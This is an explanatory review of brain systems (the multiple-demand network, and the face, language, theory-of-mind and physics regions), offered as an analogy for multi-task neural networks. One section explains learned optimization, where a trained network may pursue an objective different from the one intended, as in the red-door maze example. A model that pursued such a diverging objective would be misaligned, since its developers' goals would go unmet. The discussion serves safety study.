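# Domain-general and domain-specific systems in the human brain as an analogy for multi-task neural networks

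## The two kinds of brain system and the question about trained networks

The human brain has two broad kinds of system. Domain-specific regions respond strongly to one kind of content, such as faces or sentences, and little to others. Domain-general regions respond across many kinds of content and task. The best-known domain-general system is the multiple-demand network, a set of frontal and parietal regions whose activity rises with difficulty in many different tasks. Artificial neural networks now also learn many tasks at once, and some researchers ask whether the brain's organization can help explain how these networks work internally. For AI safety, the main question is whether training on many tasks produces a general-purpose optimizer inside the network, meaning a process that searches among options for those that score well on some internal objective.

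When a cook follows an unfamiliar recipe while a friend talks, the cook recognises the friend's face, reads the instructions and understands what the friend is saying. These tasks take little deliberation, and the brain has specialized regions for each of them. Gao, Cheung and colleagues (2026) point out in *The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* that people often extract the meaning of an overheard conversation spontaneously.

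Then the cook discovers that there is no buttermilk and has to hold the goal in mind, recall what buttermilk does in a batter, think of what else is in the fridge, reject plain milk and stop listening to the friend for a moment. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2013), in *Broad domain generality in focal regions of frontal and parietal cortex*, use the missing ingredient as an example of a problem for which nobody has ready-made brain machinery. They propose the multiple-demand network as a plausible source of the flexibility such problems require.

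Flexible behaviour still depends on the specialized systems, since the cook must read the recipe in order to change it. *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (2020) cites a long line of theory holding that complex behaviour needs a control structure to select, modify and assemble each step as needed. Although the multiple-demand network is domain-general, it shows little activity while a person only listens or reads, and becomes active when they have to do something with the words.

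### Fodor's modules and central systems

An older form of the distinction comes from *The Modularity of Mind*, a 1983 book by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. His summary of the book, *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985), describes a module as "a special-purpose computer with a proprietary database". A module uses only its current input and its own store of information, and it cannot access at least some of what the person knows. Fodor calls this informational encapsulation. The standard illustration is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Measuring the lines doesn't make the illusion go away, because whatever computes their apparent length has no access to the measurement.

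The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists the nine features that Fodor expected to find together. They include encapsulation, domain specificity, speed, mandatory operation, a fixed neural architecture and characteristic patterns of breakdown. A system must have most of them to an appreciable degree to count as a module. Fodor thought that the input systems (perception and language) qualify.

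Central systems, which form beliefs and make plans, are not limited to a closed database. Fodor argues that anything a person knows may be relevant to what that person should believe. A cook's choice of a substitute ingredient, for example, might depend on half-remembered chemistry, a friend's allergy or a shop's closing time. A system with a closed database couldn't use all of that knowledge.

Fodor inferred from this that central systems are "unlikely to exhibit articulated neuroarchitecture". If every process in central thought has access to more or less all the information, there is little reason for different parts of the tissue to do different jobs. The multiple-demand network is evidence against that prediction, because it occupies definite places. But it doesn't refute the argument about encapsulation, because a system can have a definite location and still draw on information from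 all over the brain. *Cognitive control networks in human and macaque* (Mione, Prins and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the network's scattered parts give access to many kinds of information, and that the strong connections between them allow the brain to combine it into a model of the task.

Other theorists argued instead that the whole mind consists of modules, including the parts that reason and plan. To make this plausible, they had to loosen the definition of "module". Peter Carruthers, the most thorough defender of the view, gave up encapsulation in Fodor's strict sense and eventually domain specificity as well. Because "module" now means different things to different theorists, "domain-specific" is the safer term. It describes which inputs activate a system, or which questions the system can answer, without specifying what other knowledge it can use.

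### How researchers find the regions

Most maps of these systems in healthy people come from functional MRI, which detects changes in blood oxygen rather than nerve impulses. When brain tissue becomes more active, it uses more oxygen, and nearby vessels usually respond by delivering more fresh blood than the extra demand requires. The amount of oxygen-depleted blood in the area falls, and the scanner picks up that change in each of many small blocks of tissue, or voxels. The signal changes are small. In the areas that responded to mental arithmetic, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured a 0.37% rise in the signal, with a 6.5% rise in blood flow and a 3.1% rise in oxygen use, all relative to a control task.

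Functional MRI has two limitations. The review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* (2026) explains that the signal tracks the input to a patch of tissue and the local processing there more closely than the impulses its neurons send out. Each voxel also contains many neurons, so two tasks can activate the same voxel through different neurons.

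Researchers also disagree about how well the BOLD signal tracks oxygen use. Epp and colleagues scanned 40 people and found that in about 40% of the voxels with a significant signal change, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. A reanalysis of their data, *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty* (2026), attributes most of the mismatch to noise in the estimates of oxygen use. The dispute affects the multiple-demand network less than some other findings, because researchers define the network by rises in the signal. In the original data, rises went with greater oxygen use on average, while falls had no clear metabolic meaning.

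The face region sits in roughly the same place in almost everyone, but Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025) explain in *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions* that its exact position varies too much to be found from anatomical landmarks. Researchers therefore begin with a localizer, a short comparison of two conditions in each person. To find the language regions, Gao and colleagues had people read sentences ("knowledge gained from studying earthquake waves") and strings of pronounceable nonsense ("knornepts gowled tror chovying"). Each person's language regions are the voxels that respond more to the sentences. The experimenters can then measure the same voxels during any other task.

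Averaging brain activity across participants can make a region look domain-general when it is not. Suppose that in every participant two tasks activate neighbouring patches that do not overlap, but the patches' locations vary slightly from person to person. The group average then shows a single blurred patch that seems to respond to both tasks. Fedorenko and colleagues warned that most of the earlier evidence for domain-general regions in humans was open to this objection.

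A localizer finds a brain region but does not establish what the region does. Marvi and colleagues locate the multiple-demand network by comparing responses during arithmetic with responses during listening to stories, but this comparison would also pick out a region that responds only to numbers. Showing that the network is domain-general requires measuring its response to other, unrelated tasks.

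### Where the systems lie

The table gives the main regions, with the comparisons that Marvi and colleagues list for finding them.

| What the region responds to | Where it lies | Comparison that finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Fusiform face area, on the underside of the brain just above the cerebellum | Faces against objects |
| Places | Parahippocampal place area, also on the underside | Scenes against objects |
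| Bodies | Extrastriate body area, on the outer surface beside a region for visual motion | Bodies against objects |
| Written words | Visual word form area, left hemisphere | Words against objects |
| Speech sounds | Upper part of the temporal lobe, both hemispheres | Spoken nonwords against scrambled speech |
| Language | Frontal and temporal areas, mostly left | Sentences against nonwords |
| Other people's thoughts | Where the right temporal and parietal lobes meet | Stories about false beliefs against stories about outdated photographs |
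| Many demanding tasks | Multiple-demand network, both hemispheres | Hard against easy versions of a task |

Specialization in the brain is a matter of degree. *Functional specificity in the human brain* (Kanwisher, 2010) reports that the face, place and body regions each respond about twice as strongly to their preferred category as to anything else, which is a large effect for brain imaging.

The multiple-demand network is more scattered than any of the domain-specific systems. Mione and colleagues describe nine patches: several on the outer and inner surfaces of the frontal lobe, one in the anterior insula (a fold of cortex beneath the frontal lobe), others on the outer and inner surfaces of the parietal lobe, and one towards the back of the temporal lobe. The patches contain ten core areas that respond most strongly across different demands and are strongly connected to one another. *Spatiotemporal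 characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network* (2026) notes that other authors call much the same territory the frontoparietal control network or the cognitive control network.

Domain-specific language regions often lie directly next to domain-general multiple-demand regions, and responses differ sharply on either side of the border.

### Why damage can show more than activation

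Imaging can show that a brain region is active during a task, but not whether the task requires that region. If people lose an ability after damage to a region, the region was probably necessary for that ability.

A single patient is limited evidence that two abilities depend on separate systems. If a stroke leaves somebody unable to recognise faces but still able to read, the two abilities may depend on separate systems, or recognising faces may just be harder, so that any general loss of capacity would show up there first. A second patient who cannot read but recognises faces normally makes the second explanation very hard to keep, because face recognition would have to be both the harder task and the easier one. Such a pair is a double dissociation, in which damage to A impairs function 1 and spares function 2, while damage to B does the reverse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia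 of Philosophy, impaired face recognition and impaired reading each occur in people whose cognition is otherwise normal.

Damage from strokes and tumours does not follow the borders between functional regions. Kanwisher notes that a lesion is unlikely to affect all of one region and nothing else, so patients with such precise damage are rare. In an artificial network, by contrast, researchers can disable exactly the units they choose, a procedure called ablation, and then restore them and try others.

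### Multi-task networks and learned optimization

A multi-task network is an artificial neural network that learns many tasks with a single set of weights, the numbers that set how strongly its units (artificial neurons) affect one another. During training, an algorithm such as gradient descent measures the network's error on some examples and changes every weight slightly to reduce that error. In a standard network, nobody assigns particular units to particular tasks.

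Some multi-task networks learn a handful of explicit tasks, such as recognising faces and recognising objects. Large language models are less obviously multi-task because they train on one task, predicting the next piece of text, but the text is so varied that this task contains many others. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel. Grammar narrows the choice, but a good guess may also require working out who had a motive.

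Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights for ones that score well. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when a trained network will also be an optimizer. They define an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possibilities, such as outputs, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. They call the training process the base optimizer. If it produces a network that is also an optimizer, they call the network a mesa-optimizer and the phenomenon learned optimization.

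Their example of a bottle cap falls outside the definition. The cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it runs no search and represents no objective. A human designer did the optimizing earlier, by looking through possible objects for one that would do the job. Similarly, training has optimized most image classifiers for low error, but they generally do not optimize anything themselves. A network that predicted the results of several candidate plans and picked the one with the best predicted result would itself be an optimizer. Engineers have built networks with such a search designed in, but it is an open question when training will produce one without it being designed in.

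An optimizer is defined by its internal algorithm, so good performance, even on many tasks, doesn't show that a network is one. The distinction matters because an optimizer's learned objective can differ from the one the programmers used in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and nobody can tell which until it encounters a blue door.

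### Three claims to test

The analogy between brains and multi-task networks bundles together three claims.

1. The brain has one flexible system and many specialists.
2. Training on many tasks produces the same mix in artificial networks.
3. The flexible part is, or resembles, a learned optimizer.

These claims could be wrong independently of each other. Some researchers reject the first, that the brain has both specialized and general-purpose systems, because they think each part of the brain takes part in many kinds of processing. Others reject it because they think all the brain's systems are specialized. There may also be more than one general-purpose system, since Fedorenko and colleagues assume that the parts of the multiple-demand network differ somewhat in function.

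Han and colleagues put the second claim as a question about intelligent systems in general, asking whether specialization is something that any effective optimization tends to produce or an accident of biology. They compare it to echolocation, which bats and whales evolved independently, presumably because it solves a problem they share. Studying brains alone can't answer the question, because brains also have to save energy. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and a brain uses less if most of its neurons stay silent during any one task. Specialization might exist only for that reason. A standard artificial network is under no pressure to save energy, so if it develops specialized parts anyway, the pressure to perform well must be enough to produce them.

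That reasoning covers only domain-specific systems, however. Han and colleagues treat the multiple-demand network as the brain's system for formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), one of four domains alongside language, social reasoning and physical reasoning. If a trained network has separate units for formal reasoning, they are another domain-specific system. Evidence for a domain-general system would have to show that the same units matter for hard problems across many domains.

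The third claim goes furthest beyond the evidence that brain imaging can supply. Hubinger and colleagues, who argue that variety among tasks favours learned optimization, compare evolution to a base optimizer and human brains to the mesa-optimizers it produced. But they offer this as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They also use "mesa-optimizer" to mean the whole neural network, and warn against picturing it as a subsystem or a little agent inside the network. So the multiple-demand network could at most be the part of the brain that does much of the searching.

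A flexible system might not search at all. It could instead be useful for routing, which means selecting which specialized processes run, on what information and in what order, without doing their work. Routing need not involve comparing options against an objective. Mione and colleagues had people move their eyes step by step through an on-screen maze towards a goal, and compared this with following a prescribed path. Choosing the way to the goal activated the multiple-demand network. Perhaps the participants compared whole routes and picked the shortest, which would fit the definition of search. But they could also have followed a simple rule, moving closer to the goal whenever that way was open, and the brain scans might have looked much the same.

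## Brain imaging of regions that respond to almost any difficult task

John Duncan and Adrian Owen (2000) made an early case for the multiple-demand network using results published by other laboratories. They pooled activation peaks, the points where the brain responded most strongly, from studies of difficult tasks of very different kinds. They found that the peaks in the frontal lobe fell in the same few places.

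The earlier objection to averaging also applies to pooling, because different people performed the different tasks. Two sets of peaks can fall in largely the same regions even if no single brain has a spot that responds to both tasks.

Many researchers believed that language overlaps in the frontal lobe with executive processes, such as holding items in memory or suppressing a habit. Fedorenko and colleagues had already found that this overlap disappeared when they analysed people one at a time. The overlap between tasks in the rest of the multiple-demand network might also have disappeared under individual analysis.

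### Seven tasks in the same brains

Fedorenko and colleagues tested whether the same voxels in one person's brain respond to many kinds of difficulty. Forty people did a localizer task, and 13 to 16 people did each of six other tasks. Every task had an easy version and a hard one.

| Task | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, then a memory question (the localizer) | Sentences | Strings of nonwords |
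| Arithmetic | Add three numbers between 2 and 4 to a starting number | Add three numbers between 6 and 8 |
| Spatial memory | Remember four squares in a grid | Remember eight |
| Verbal memory | Remember four digit names | Remember eight |
| Conflict between digits | Press the button for the odd digit out, which sits in the matching place ("100") | The odd digit sits in the wrong place ("212") |
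| Conflict between words | The same task with words such as LEFT and MIDDLE | The odd word sits in the wrong place |
| Colour naming (the Stroop task) | Say the print colour of words such as HUGE | Say the print colour of colour words, which often name a different colour |

The localizer identifies voxels that respond more to nonwords than to sentences, the reverse of the usual language comparison. Nonwords are harder to remember. People answered 80% of the memory questions correctly after nonwords and 85% after sentences, and they took about 110 milliseconds longer after nonwords. The experimenters selected each person's qualifying voxels within 18 anatomical zones of the frontal and parietal lobes and measured how those voxels responded to the other tasks. They measured the response to the localizer itself in a separate run, because voxels picked for showing a large difference will show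 it again in the same data, even if the difference is noise.

Most of the regions responded more to the hard version in at least six of the seven tasks. On average, at least half of the voxels in these regions showed a significant effect of their own in the other six tasks, so the effect did not depend on a few strong voxels. Choosing a different task as the localizer gave similar results. No single kind of material or response can explain the pattern, because the tasks involved words, digits and locations, and people answered the Stroop task aloud and the others with a button.

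To test whether any large piece of cortex would contain some voxels that behave this way, Fedorenko and colleagues ran the same procedure on four zones in the temporal poles, the front tips of the temporal lobes. Slightly under half of the participants had any qualifying voxels there, and the average was only seven per zone. These voxels didn't respond more to nonwords in the separate run, and they showed no effect of difficulty in any of the other six tasks. Voxels in the same zones that responded more to sentences did so again very reliably, so poor signal doesn't explain the result.

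The left anterior cingulate, on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, and the zones near the front of the lobe's underside responded to difficulty in fewer tasks than the other frontal zones. On the underside, this pattern was clearer on the left than on the right. With about 15 people per task, some effects in these zones may have been too small to detect.

For these seven tasks, the experiment answers the objection about averaging. Shashidhara, Spronkers and Erez found in *Individual-subject functional localization increases univariate activation but not multivariate pattern discriminability* that locating the network separately in each person raises its measured activation, as one would expect if group maps mix the network with neighbouring regions.

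### A finer map from 449 people

Moataz Assem and colleagues mapped these regions more precisely in *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, using scans of 449 people from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection of brain data. Software divided each person's cortex into 180 areas per hemisphere based on its thickness, its myelin content (the fatty insulation around nerve fibres), its responses to tasks and its pattern of activity at rest. The researchers could therefore match an area across people even when its position and shape differed.

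The team looked for areas that responded in all three of the following comparisons:

- **Memory:** people watched a series of pictures and pressed a button when one matched the picture two steps earlier. In the easy version they watched for a fixed target.
- **Reasoning:** people worked out whether one pair of objects differed in shape or texture, then judged whether a second pair differed in the same way. The easy version told them which feature to compare.
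- **Arithmetic:** people solved spoken sums, and in the comparison condition they listened to short stories and answered questions about them.

Twenty-seven areas passed, which make up the nine patches described earlier. Ten are the core areas, and Assem's team named the other 17 the penumbra. When the team repeated the analysis in two separate groups of 210 people, they recovered 24 and 25 of the 27 areas and found no new ones. Hard tasks also activated parts of the cerebellum and the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain.

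On the finer map, the strongest activity in one frontal patch lies just in front of the frontal eye field, in a separate area. This makes it less likely that the activity comes from eye movements, as had been suspected because that field helps to control them and hard tasks often involve more of them. The patch in the temporal lobe also responded to sums that people only heard, which weakens the earlier suspicion that its activity was a side effect of paying closer attention to pictures.

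However, three comparisons are a narrower test of generality than seven, and arithmetic differs from listening to a story in many ways besides difficulty. The method also averages activity over each whole area, so two tasks could use different halves of an area and still appear to share it.

In *Basis of executive functions in fine-grained architecture*, Assem, Shashidhara and colleagues (2024) examined activity within the areas by scanning 37 people on three demanding tasks: a memory task, one in which the rule kept changing, and one in which people sometimes had to stop a response they had begun. Within individual people, the same points on the cortical surface responded to all three tasks in eight of the nine patches. The temporal patch showed little or no overlap.

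### Differences within the network

The same experiment also found differences between the tasks that coarser maps had blurred. All three tasks activated the core, but activity peaked towards a different edge for each. Stopping a response shifted the peak towards the cingulo-opercular network, which borders several of the core areas. Switching rules shifted it towards a network for directing visual attention, and the memory task shifted it towards the default mode network, a set of regions that usually become less active during demanding tasks. Many points in the core did not respond significantly more to any one task than to the others.

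All 27 areas respond to difficulty, but each responds more to some tasks than to others, and these preferences are stable. In the Human Connectome Project data, the pattern of responses across the areas for a given task was almost identical in two separate groups of people, with a correlation above 0.98. Between different tasks, the correlation was only about 0.5 to 0.6. Reasoning produced relatively more activity near the front of the frontal lobe, and arithmetic produced relatively more in the upper parietal lobe.

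The network can also appear more or less sensitive to content depending on which conditions one compares. In *Precise Topology of Adjacent Domain-General and Sensory-Biased Regions in the Human Brain*, Assem, Shashidhara and colleagues (2021) had 37 people do a memory task with pictures on one day and sounds on another. In the easy version, participants had to notice when an item matched the one just before it. In the hard version, they had to notice when it matched the item three steps back. The extra activity in the hard version was nearly the same for pictures and sounds, with a correlation of 0.96 between the two maps of the cortex. The correlation within individual participants averaged 0.71, so the match was not a product of averaging across people.

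But when the team compared the easy tasks with looking at a blank screen, 41 of the network's 56 areas (28 in each hemisphere) responded more to the picture task than to the sound task. Some of the sharpest changes in preference were just outside the core, where patches that favour vision alternate with patches that favour hearing. *Category-biased patches encircle domain-general cortex* (Assem, Shashidhara and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar arrangement in the prefrontal cortex for patches that favour faces or places.

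Most of the evidence about the multiple-demand network comes from subtracting activity during an easy task from activity during a hard one. This removes whatever the two tasks have in common, including any response to the material itself. A region could respond mostly to pictures but add the same small amount of activity for any kind of difficulty, and the subtraction would make it look completely domain-general. The multiple-demand network is a less extreme case, since sounds activate it too, but "domain-general" describes its response to added difficulty better than its total activity.

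### One network or two

Researchers can also map networks without giving people a task. While a person lies still in the scanner, activity in connected regions tends to rise and fall together, so regions with matching fluctuations probably belong to one network. A single short scan produces a noisy map, so Du, DiNicola and colleagues (2024), in *Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals*, scanned each person many times. They developed their method on two people with 31 sessions each, then applied it to 15 others with 8 to 11 sessions each.

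In these individuals, the frontoparietal territory split into two adjacent networks. Du and colleagues then gave the 15 people a memory task with faces, letters, words and scenes. Both networks responded more when people had to remember more, for all four kinds of material, but the increase was much larger in one network. The researchers had drawn the borders from the resting scans, so they had not chosen the regions for responding to the task.

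Three other networks lay next to this pair. One responds to language, one to thinking about other people, and one to remembered or imagined scenes. None of the three responded more when memory load increased. The same cluster of five networks appeared in the parietal, temporal and frontal lobes, so general and specialized regions seem to lie side by side in much of the cortex furthest from sensory and motor areas.

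The split complicates the claim that the brain has a single flexible system, but it doesn't yet show that there are two with different functions. Du and colleagues tested flexibility by varying the material in one kind of memory task, and the weaker network may perform the same function as its neighbour to a lesser degree. To show that their functions differ, researchers would need to find a demand that activates the weaker network more than its neighbour.

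### The search for a counterpart in macaques

Much of what researchers know about single neurons in these regions comes from macaque monkeys, so it matters whether macaques have a similar network. The researchers who ran the eye-movement maze described earlier also scanned two macaques while they did a simpler version, in which the goal was always two steps away.

In the monkeys, choosing a route activated several regions that resemble parts of the human network, including one on the inner surface of the frontal lobe and one around the insula. The outer surface of the frontal lobe matched less well, because humans have several separate patches there and the monkeys had one large one. Parietal activity appeared in only one of the two monkeys. This can't be a simple difference between species, and it is hard to explain with only two animals.

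Caution is also needed because the monkeys trained in stages over a long period, while the people learned the task in one session, and practice might change which regions a task needs. The monkeys also showed strong activity in regions for touch and movement, perhaps because they moved more in the scanner. Above all, one task cannot show that a network is domain-general. But earlier macaque studies of task switching and of looking away from a target found activity in some of the same places, which makes a corresponding network plausible.

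### What a shared response can show

People take longer on hard tasks than on easy ones, make more mistakes, and have to concentrate and try harder. Any of these differences might explain why the same brain regions respond to both arithmetic and colour naming, even if the two tasks have no other process in common.

Time is the easiest of these to test. The blood-oxygen signal accumulates, so a region that was equally active until the person answered would produce a larger signal on slower trials. In the rule-switching task, people took about 986 milliseconds to answer when the rule could change and 726 when it could not, so this effect could have contributed. In the memory task with sounds, Assem and colleagues found that activity in the network rose in the hard version, although people answered in 1.33 seconds, compared with 1.31 in the easy one, a difference that could be chance. Accuracy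 fell from 92% to 78%. Slow answers therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the result doesn't fully rule out time, because people may go on rehearsing the last three sounds after they have answered.

Shashidhara and colleagues (2019), in *Progressive Recruitment of the Frontoparietal Multiple-demand System with Increased Task Complexity*, varied the kind of challenge within a single maze task. They made it more complex by combining two simple tasks, and added time pressure by making the maze fade while people planned a route. Some of the time-pressured trials also offered the chance of a substantial reward. The simple tasks activated only regions toward the back of the network, including the rear of its part of the frontal lobe's outer surface. Greater complexity, time pressure and reward each increased activity across most of the network, though not equally.

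The time-pressure result is further evidence against the idea that activity only reflects time spent, since people saw the maze for less time. The reward result suggests that difficulty cannot be the only thing that drives the network, because a prize does not make a maze harder. People presumably tried harder because they had something to gain, which is roughly what we would expect if the network's activity reflected effort.

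Two findings suggest that effort alone does not explain these responses. First, the response is selective. Fedorenko and colleagues report that the language regions respond little or not at all to hard arithmetic and that the default mode network becomes less active, which would not be expected if effort simply raised activity throughout the brain. Second, some studies find that hard visual judgements, such as telling apart two patterns in a poor image, barely activate the network, even though they take effort and cause many errors. In *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex*, Assem's team suggest that image quality limits performance in such tasks and that combining the parts of the task is easy. Other studies do find activity in the network during hard visual judgements, so this evidence is promising but unsettled.

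Effort and attention may also not be rival explanations. Trying harder at a maze may mean keeping the goal in mind more firmly or checking a route before committing to it. If the network does those things, "effort" is a loose name for its function. A true rival explanation would be that the activity accompanies hard thinking without contributing to it. Brain scans cannot rule this out, but studies of people with damage to these regions are a better test.

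Two tasks can activate the same voxel without activating the same neurons. In the seven-task experiment each voxel measured about 2 by 2 by 4 mm, large enough to contain both neurons that respond only to hard sums and neurons that respond only to colour conflict. Analysing each participant separately showed that different tasks do not use separate patches a few millimetres apart, but it could not show that they use the same cells. Fedorenko and colleagues acknowledge that functional MRI has far lower resolution than single-cell recording. For evidence about single cells, they cite neurons in monkeys that change what they respond to when the task changes.

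Even if the same cells responded to different tasks, that would not prove that they performed the same computation in each. A temperature sensor on a computer's main processor would respond to every task in a seven-task test, because the processor heats up during video editing, chess and large spreadsheets alike. The sensor's readings would show that very different programs use the same general-purpose part, but not what any of them was computing.

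## Brain imaging of regions that respond to one kind of content

To show that a brain region is domain-specific, researchers have to test it on many other kinds of task and find it nearly inactive. They can't test every task, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many alternatives they have ruled out.

### Faces

In *The Fusiform Face Area*, Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun (1997) found that 12 of 15 people had an area in the fusiform gyrus, a ridge on the underside of the brain, that responded more to faces than to common objects. The area might respond more to faces because they are human, because they hold people's attention, or because telling them apart means noticing small differences within a single category. The researchers tried to separate these explanations.

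They then tested the same area with new comparisons, in groups of five people. It responded more to faces than to scrambled versions of them, so patches of light and dark could not explain the response. It also responded more to faces than to houses, although houses too form a single category of similar things, and more to faces with the hair hidden than to hands, which are also human. The difference between faces and hands remained when people had to watch for repeated pictures, which made them pay attention to both.

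Whether a brain region appears specific to one kind of content depends heavily on the comparison used. McCarthy, Puce and colleagues (1997), in *Face-Specific Processing in the Human Fusiform Gyrus*, found that flowers activated the fusiform gyrus in both hemispheres when shown among meaningless shapes, but not when shown among pictures of objects. The first comparison alone could have suggested a region specialized for flowers. With objects as the comparison, a small region, mostly on the right, responded specifically to faces.

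In *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, James Haxby and colleagues (2001) challenged the idea of a face area. They examined the pattern of stronger and weaker responses across many voxels rather than the average response of one area. Six people viewed faces, cats, five kinds of man-made object and nonsense pictures. The team split each person's data in half and checked whether, for example, the pattern for shoes in one half matched the pattern for shoes in the other half better than the pattern for bottles. These comparisons were correct 96% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

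Haxby's team then removed the voxels that responded most strongly to the categories they were comparing, and accuracy was still 94%. Patterns in the voxels that responded most to faces also distinguished between other categories. On this view, weak responses are part of how the brain represents an object, and the "face area" is only where a much wider pattern of responses to faces is strongest.

Mona Spiridon and Kanwisher (2002) replied with a similar experiment. They confirmed that patterns across the wider region distinguish between categories, but found that patterns within the face area distinguished poorly between two non-face categories. More generally, even if a computer can tell shoes from bottles by decoding signals from the face area, the rest of the brain may not use that information.

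The two sets of results are compatible. The face area responds far more strongly to faces than to anything else, but information about faces can extend well beyond it.

### Language

Language is a less obvious candidate for specialization, because understanding a sentence seems to require abilities that many other tasks also use. A reader has to remember earlier words, anticipate later ones and discard meanings that turn out to be wrong.

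Fedorenko, Behr and Kanwisher (2011) ran the study mentioned earlier, in which the overlap between language and other tasks disappeared once they analysed people individually. According to MIT News' *Localizing language in the brain*, each person did a language localizer and then some of seven other tasks: one on arithmetic, two on working memory, three on cognitive control and one on music. Eight of the nine language regions showed no significant response to any of the seven.

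A non-significant result may only mean that a study was too small to detect an effect, so the size of the responses matters more. Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024), in *The language network as a natural kind*, report that the language network responds at least twice as strongly to language as to any other material or task they compared. It responds to speech, writing and sign language, and when people speak or type. It shows little or no response to music, logic puzzles, faces or gestures.

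The network does not perfectly match what we ordinarily call language. It responds as strongly to a list of unconnected sentences as to a coherent passage, so other regions must help join sentences into a story. It also responds to some degree when people judge the meaning of pictures. That activity may be unnecessary for the task, since people with severe language loss can still judge what pictures mean.

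Fedorenko and colleagues no longer count one area, in the angular gyrus of the parietal lobe, as part of the network, partly because it also responds strongly to meaningful material other than language. Dropping areas for being unselective makes the remaining network selective partly by definition. But they also excluded the area because its activity is less closely correlated with the rest of the network and because it is insensitive to complex grammar. The network is also not just a product of the localizer, since Cory Shain and Fedorenko found it from the rise and fall of brain activity alone, whatever people were doing, according to Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Potential language-specific brain network identified*.

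The brain's language network may be larger than the classic maps suggest. In July 2026, MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported that Agata Wolna, Fedorenko and colleagues had searched scans of 772 people for small or weakly responding language regions. They found 17 regions outside the usual frontal and temporal areas, which together make up about 5% of the brain's volume. Some were selective for language, but three of the five in the cerebellum also responded to other cognitive tasks.

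### Whether the multiple-demand network helps with sentences

The language network might handle only language and still depend on the multiple-demand network. Evgeniia Diachek and colleagues (2020) examined this possibility in 481 people. According to the summary of their results in *The neural correlates of novel versus familiar metaphors in healthy young adults*, the multiple-demand network responded strongly when people had an explicit task, such as rating sentences or judging whether they were plausible, but not when they only listened or read. The language network responded equally in both situations.

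Gao and colleagues had fifty-two people read sentences and strings of nonwords under six conditions, ranging from passive reading to answering questions that required close attention to meaning. The language network responded robustly to sentences in all six. The multiple-demand network responded to both sentences and nonwords when there was a task. Its activity therefore seems to depend on what people have to do with the text rather than on understanding it.

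These results apply best to clear, ordinary sentences. *A 3.5-minute-long reading-based fMRI localizer for the language network* notes that some studies have found activity in the multiple-demand network during effortful comprehension. This network may well help a listener in a noisy room, even if it contributes little to following a clear conversation.

In *Similarity of Computations Across Domains Does Not Imply Shared Implementation*, Fedorenko and Shain (2021) consider two ways the brain could perform operations that are useful in many domains, such as retrieving something from memory, predicting what comes next and building a structure out of parts. One general circuit could perform these operations for every domain, or each specialized system could perform its own version on the knowledge it stores. For language, they favour the second design, because the language network responds to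 many aspects of comprehension while the multiple-demand network shows no sensitivity to linguistic variables.

The same reasoning applies to artificial networks. A network that makes predictions in both chess and conversation may use one component for both or two that learned to predict separately, and only examining its internal workings can show which.

### Other people's thoughts

Brain activity while someone works out what another person believes could reflect difficult reasoning of any kind, or simply a response to the presence of a person. Saxe and Kanwisher (2003), in *People thinking about thinking people*, tested both possibilities, focusing on the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes.

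In one comparison, people read stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. For example, a photograph shows an apple on a tree, but the wind has since blown the apple down. A person who left before the wind rose would have a similarly outdated belief about the apple. Both kinds of story require the reader to keep a representation separate from reality, but only the belief stories involve a mind. The region responded to the belief stories and not to the photograph stories. It also responded more to stories about a person's thoughts than to descriptions of a person's appearance, so the presence of a person was not enough to produce the full response.

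Koster-Hale and Saxe (2013) show the average result of the same kind of comparison in 63 people. Thinking about beliefs activated the junction in both hemispheres, along with areas on the inner surfaces of the frontal and parietal lobes and further forward in the temporal lobe.

Saxe (2009), in *Theory of mind neural basis*, treats it as a critical question whether this network is domain-specific. Jason Mitchell (2008) challenged that view when he found that part of the right junction also responded when people had to redirect their attention to an unexpected place. Jonathan Scholz, Saxe and colleagues (2009) then scanned people at higher resolution and found that the theory-of-mind and attention tasks activated neighbouring areas with different peaks, so here too the two functions may belong to two regions rather than one.

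### Physical events

People can also predict how objects will move, such as whether a stack of plates will fall. Jason Fischer, Kanwisher and colleagues (2016) asked whether this ability has its own brain regions. They showed 12 people videos of unstable towers made of yellow and blue blocks. In one task, people judged which side of the floor more blocks would land on. In the other, they judged whether the towers in the same videos had more yellow or blue blocks. The two tasks were equally difficult, but predicting the fall produced more activity in a set of frontal and parietal regions.

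*Distinct and shared neural resources* notes that regions of this kind respond to films and stories about physical interactions as well as to towers of blocks. However, they lie in much the same parts of the brain as the multiple-demand network.

Kean, Fung and colleagues, in *Intuitive physical reasoning is not mediated by linguistic nor exclusively domain-general abstract representations*, repeated the tower experiment with 40 people. Twenty-nine of them also did a spatial memory task used to locate the multiple-demand network. Activity in that network was only slightly higher when people predicted the fall than when they judged the colours. The difference was much larger in the physics regions.

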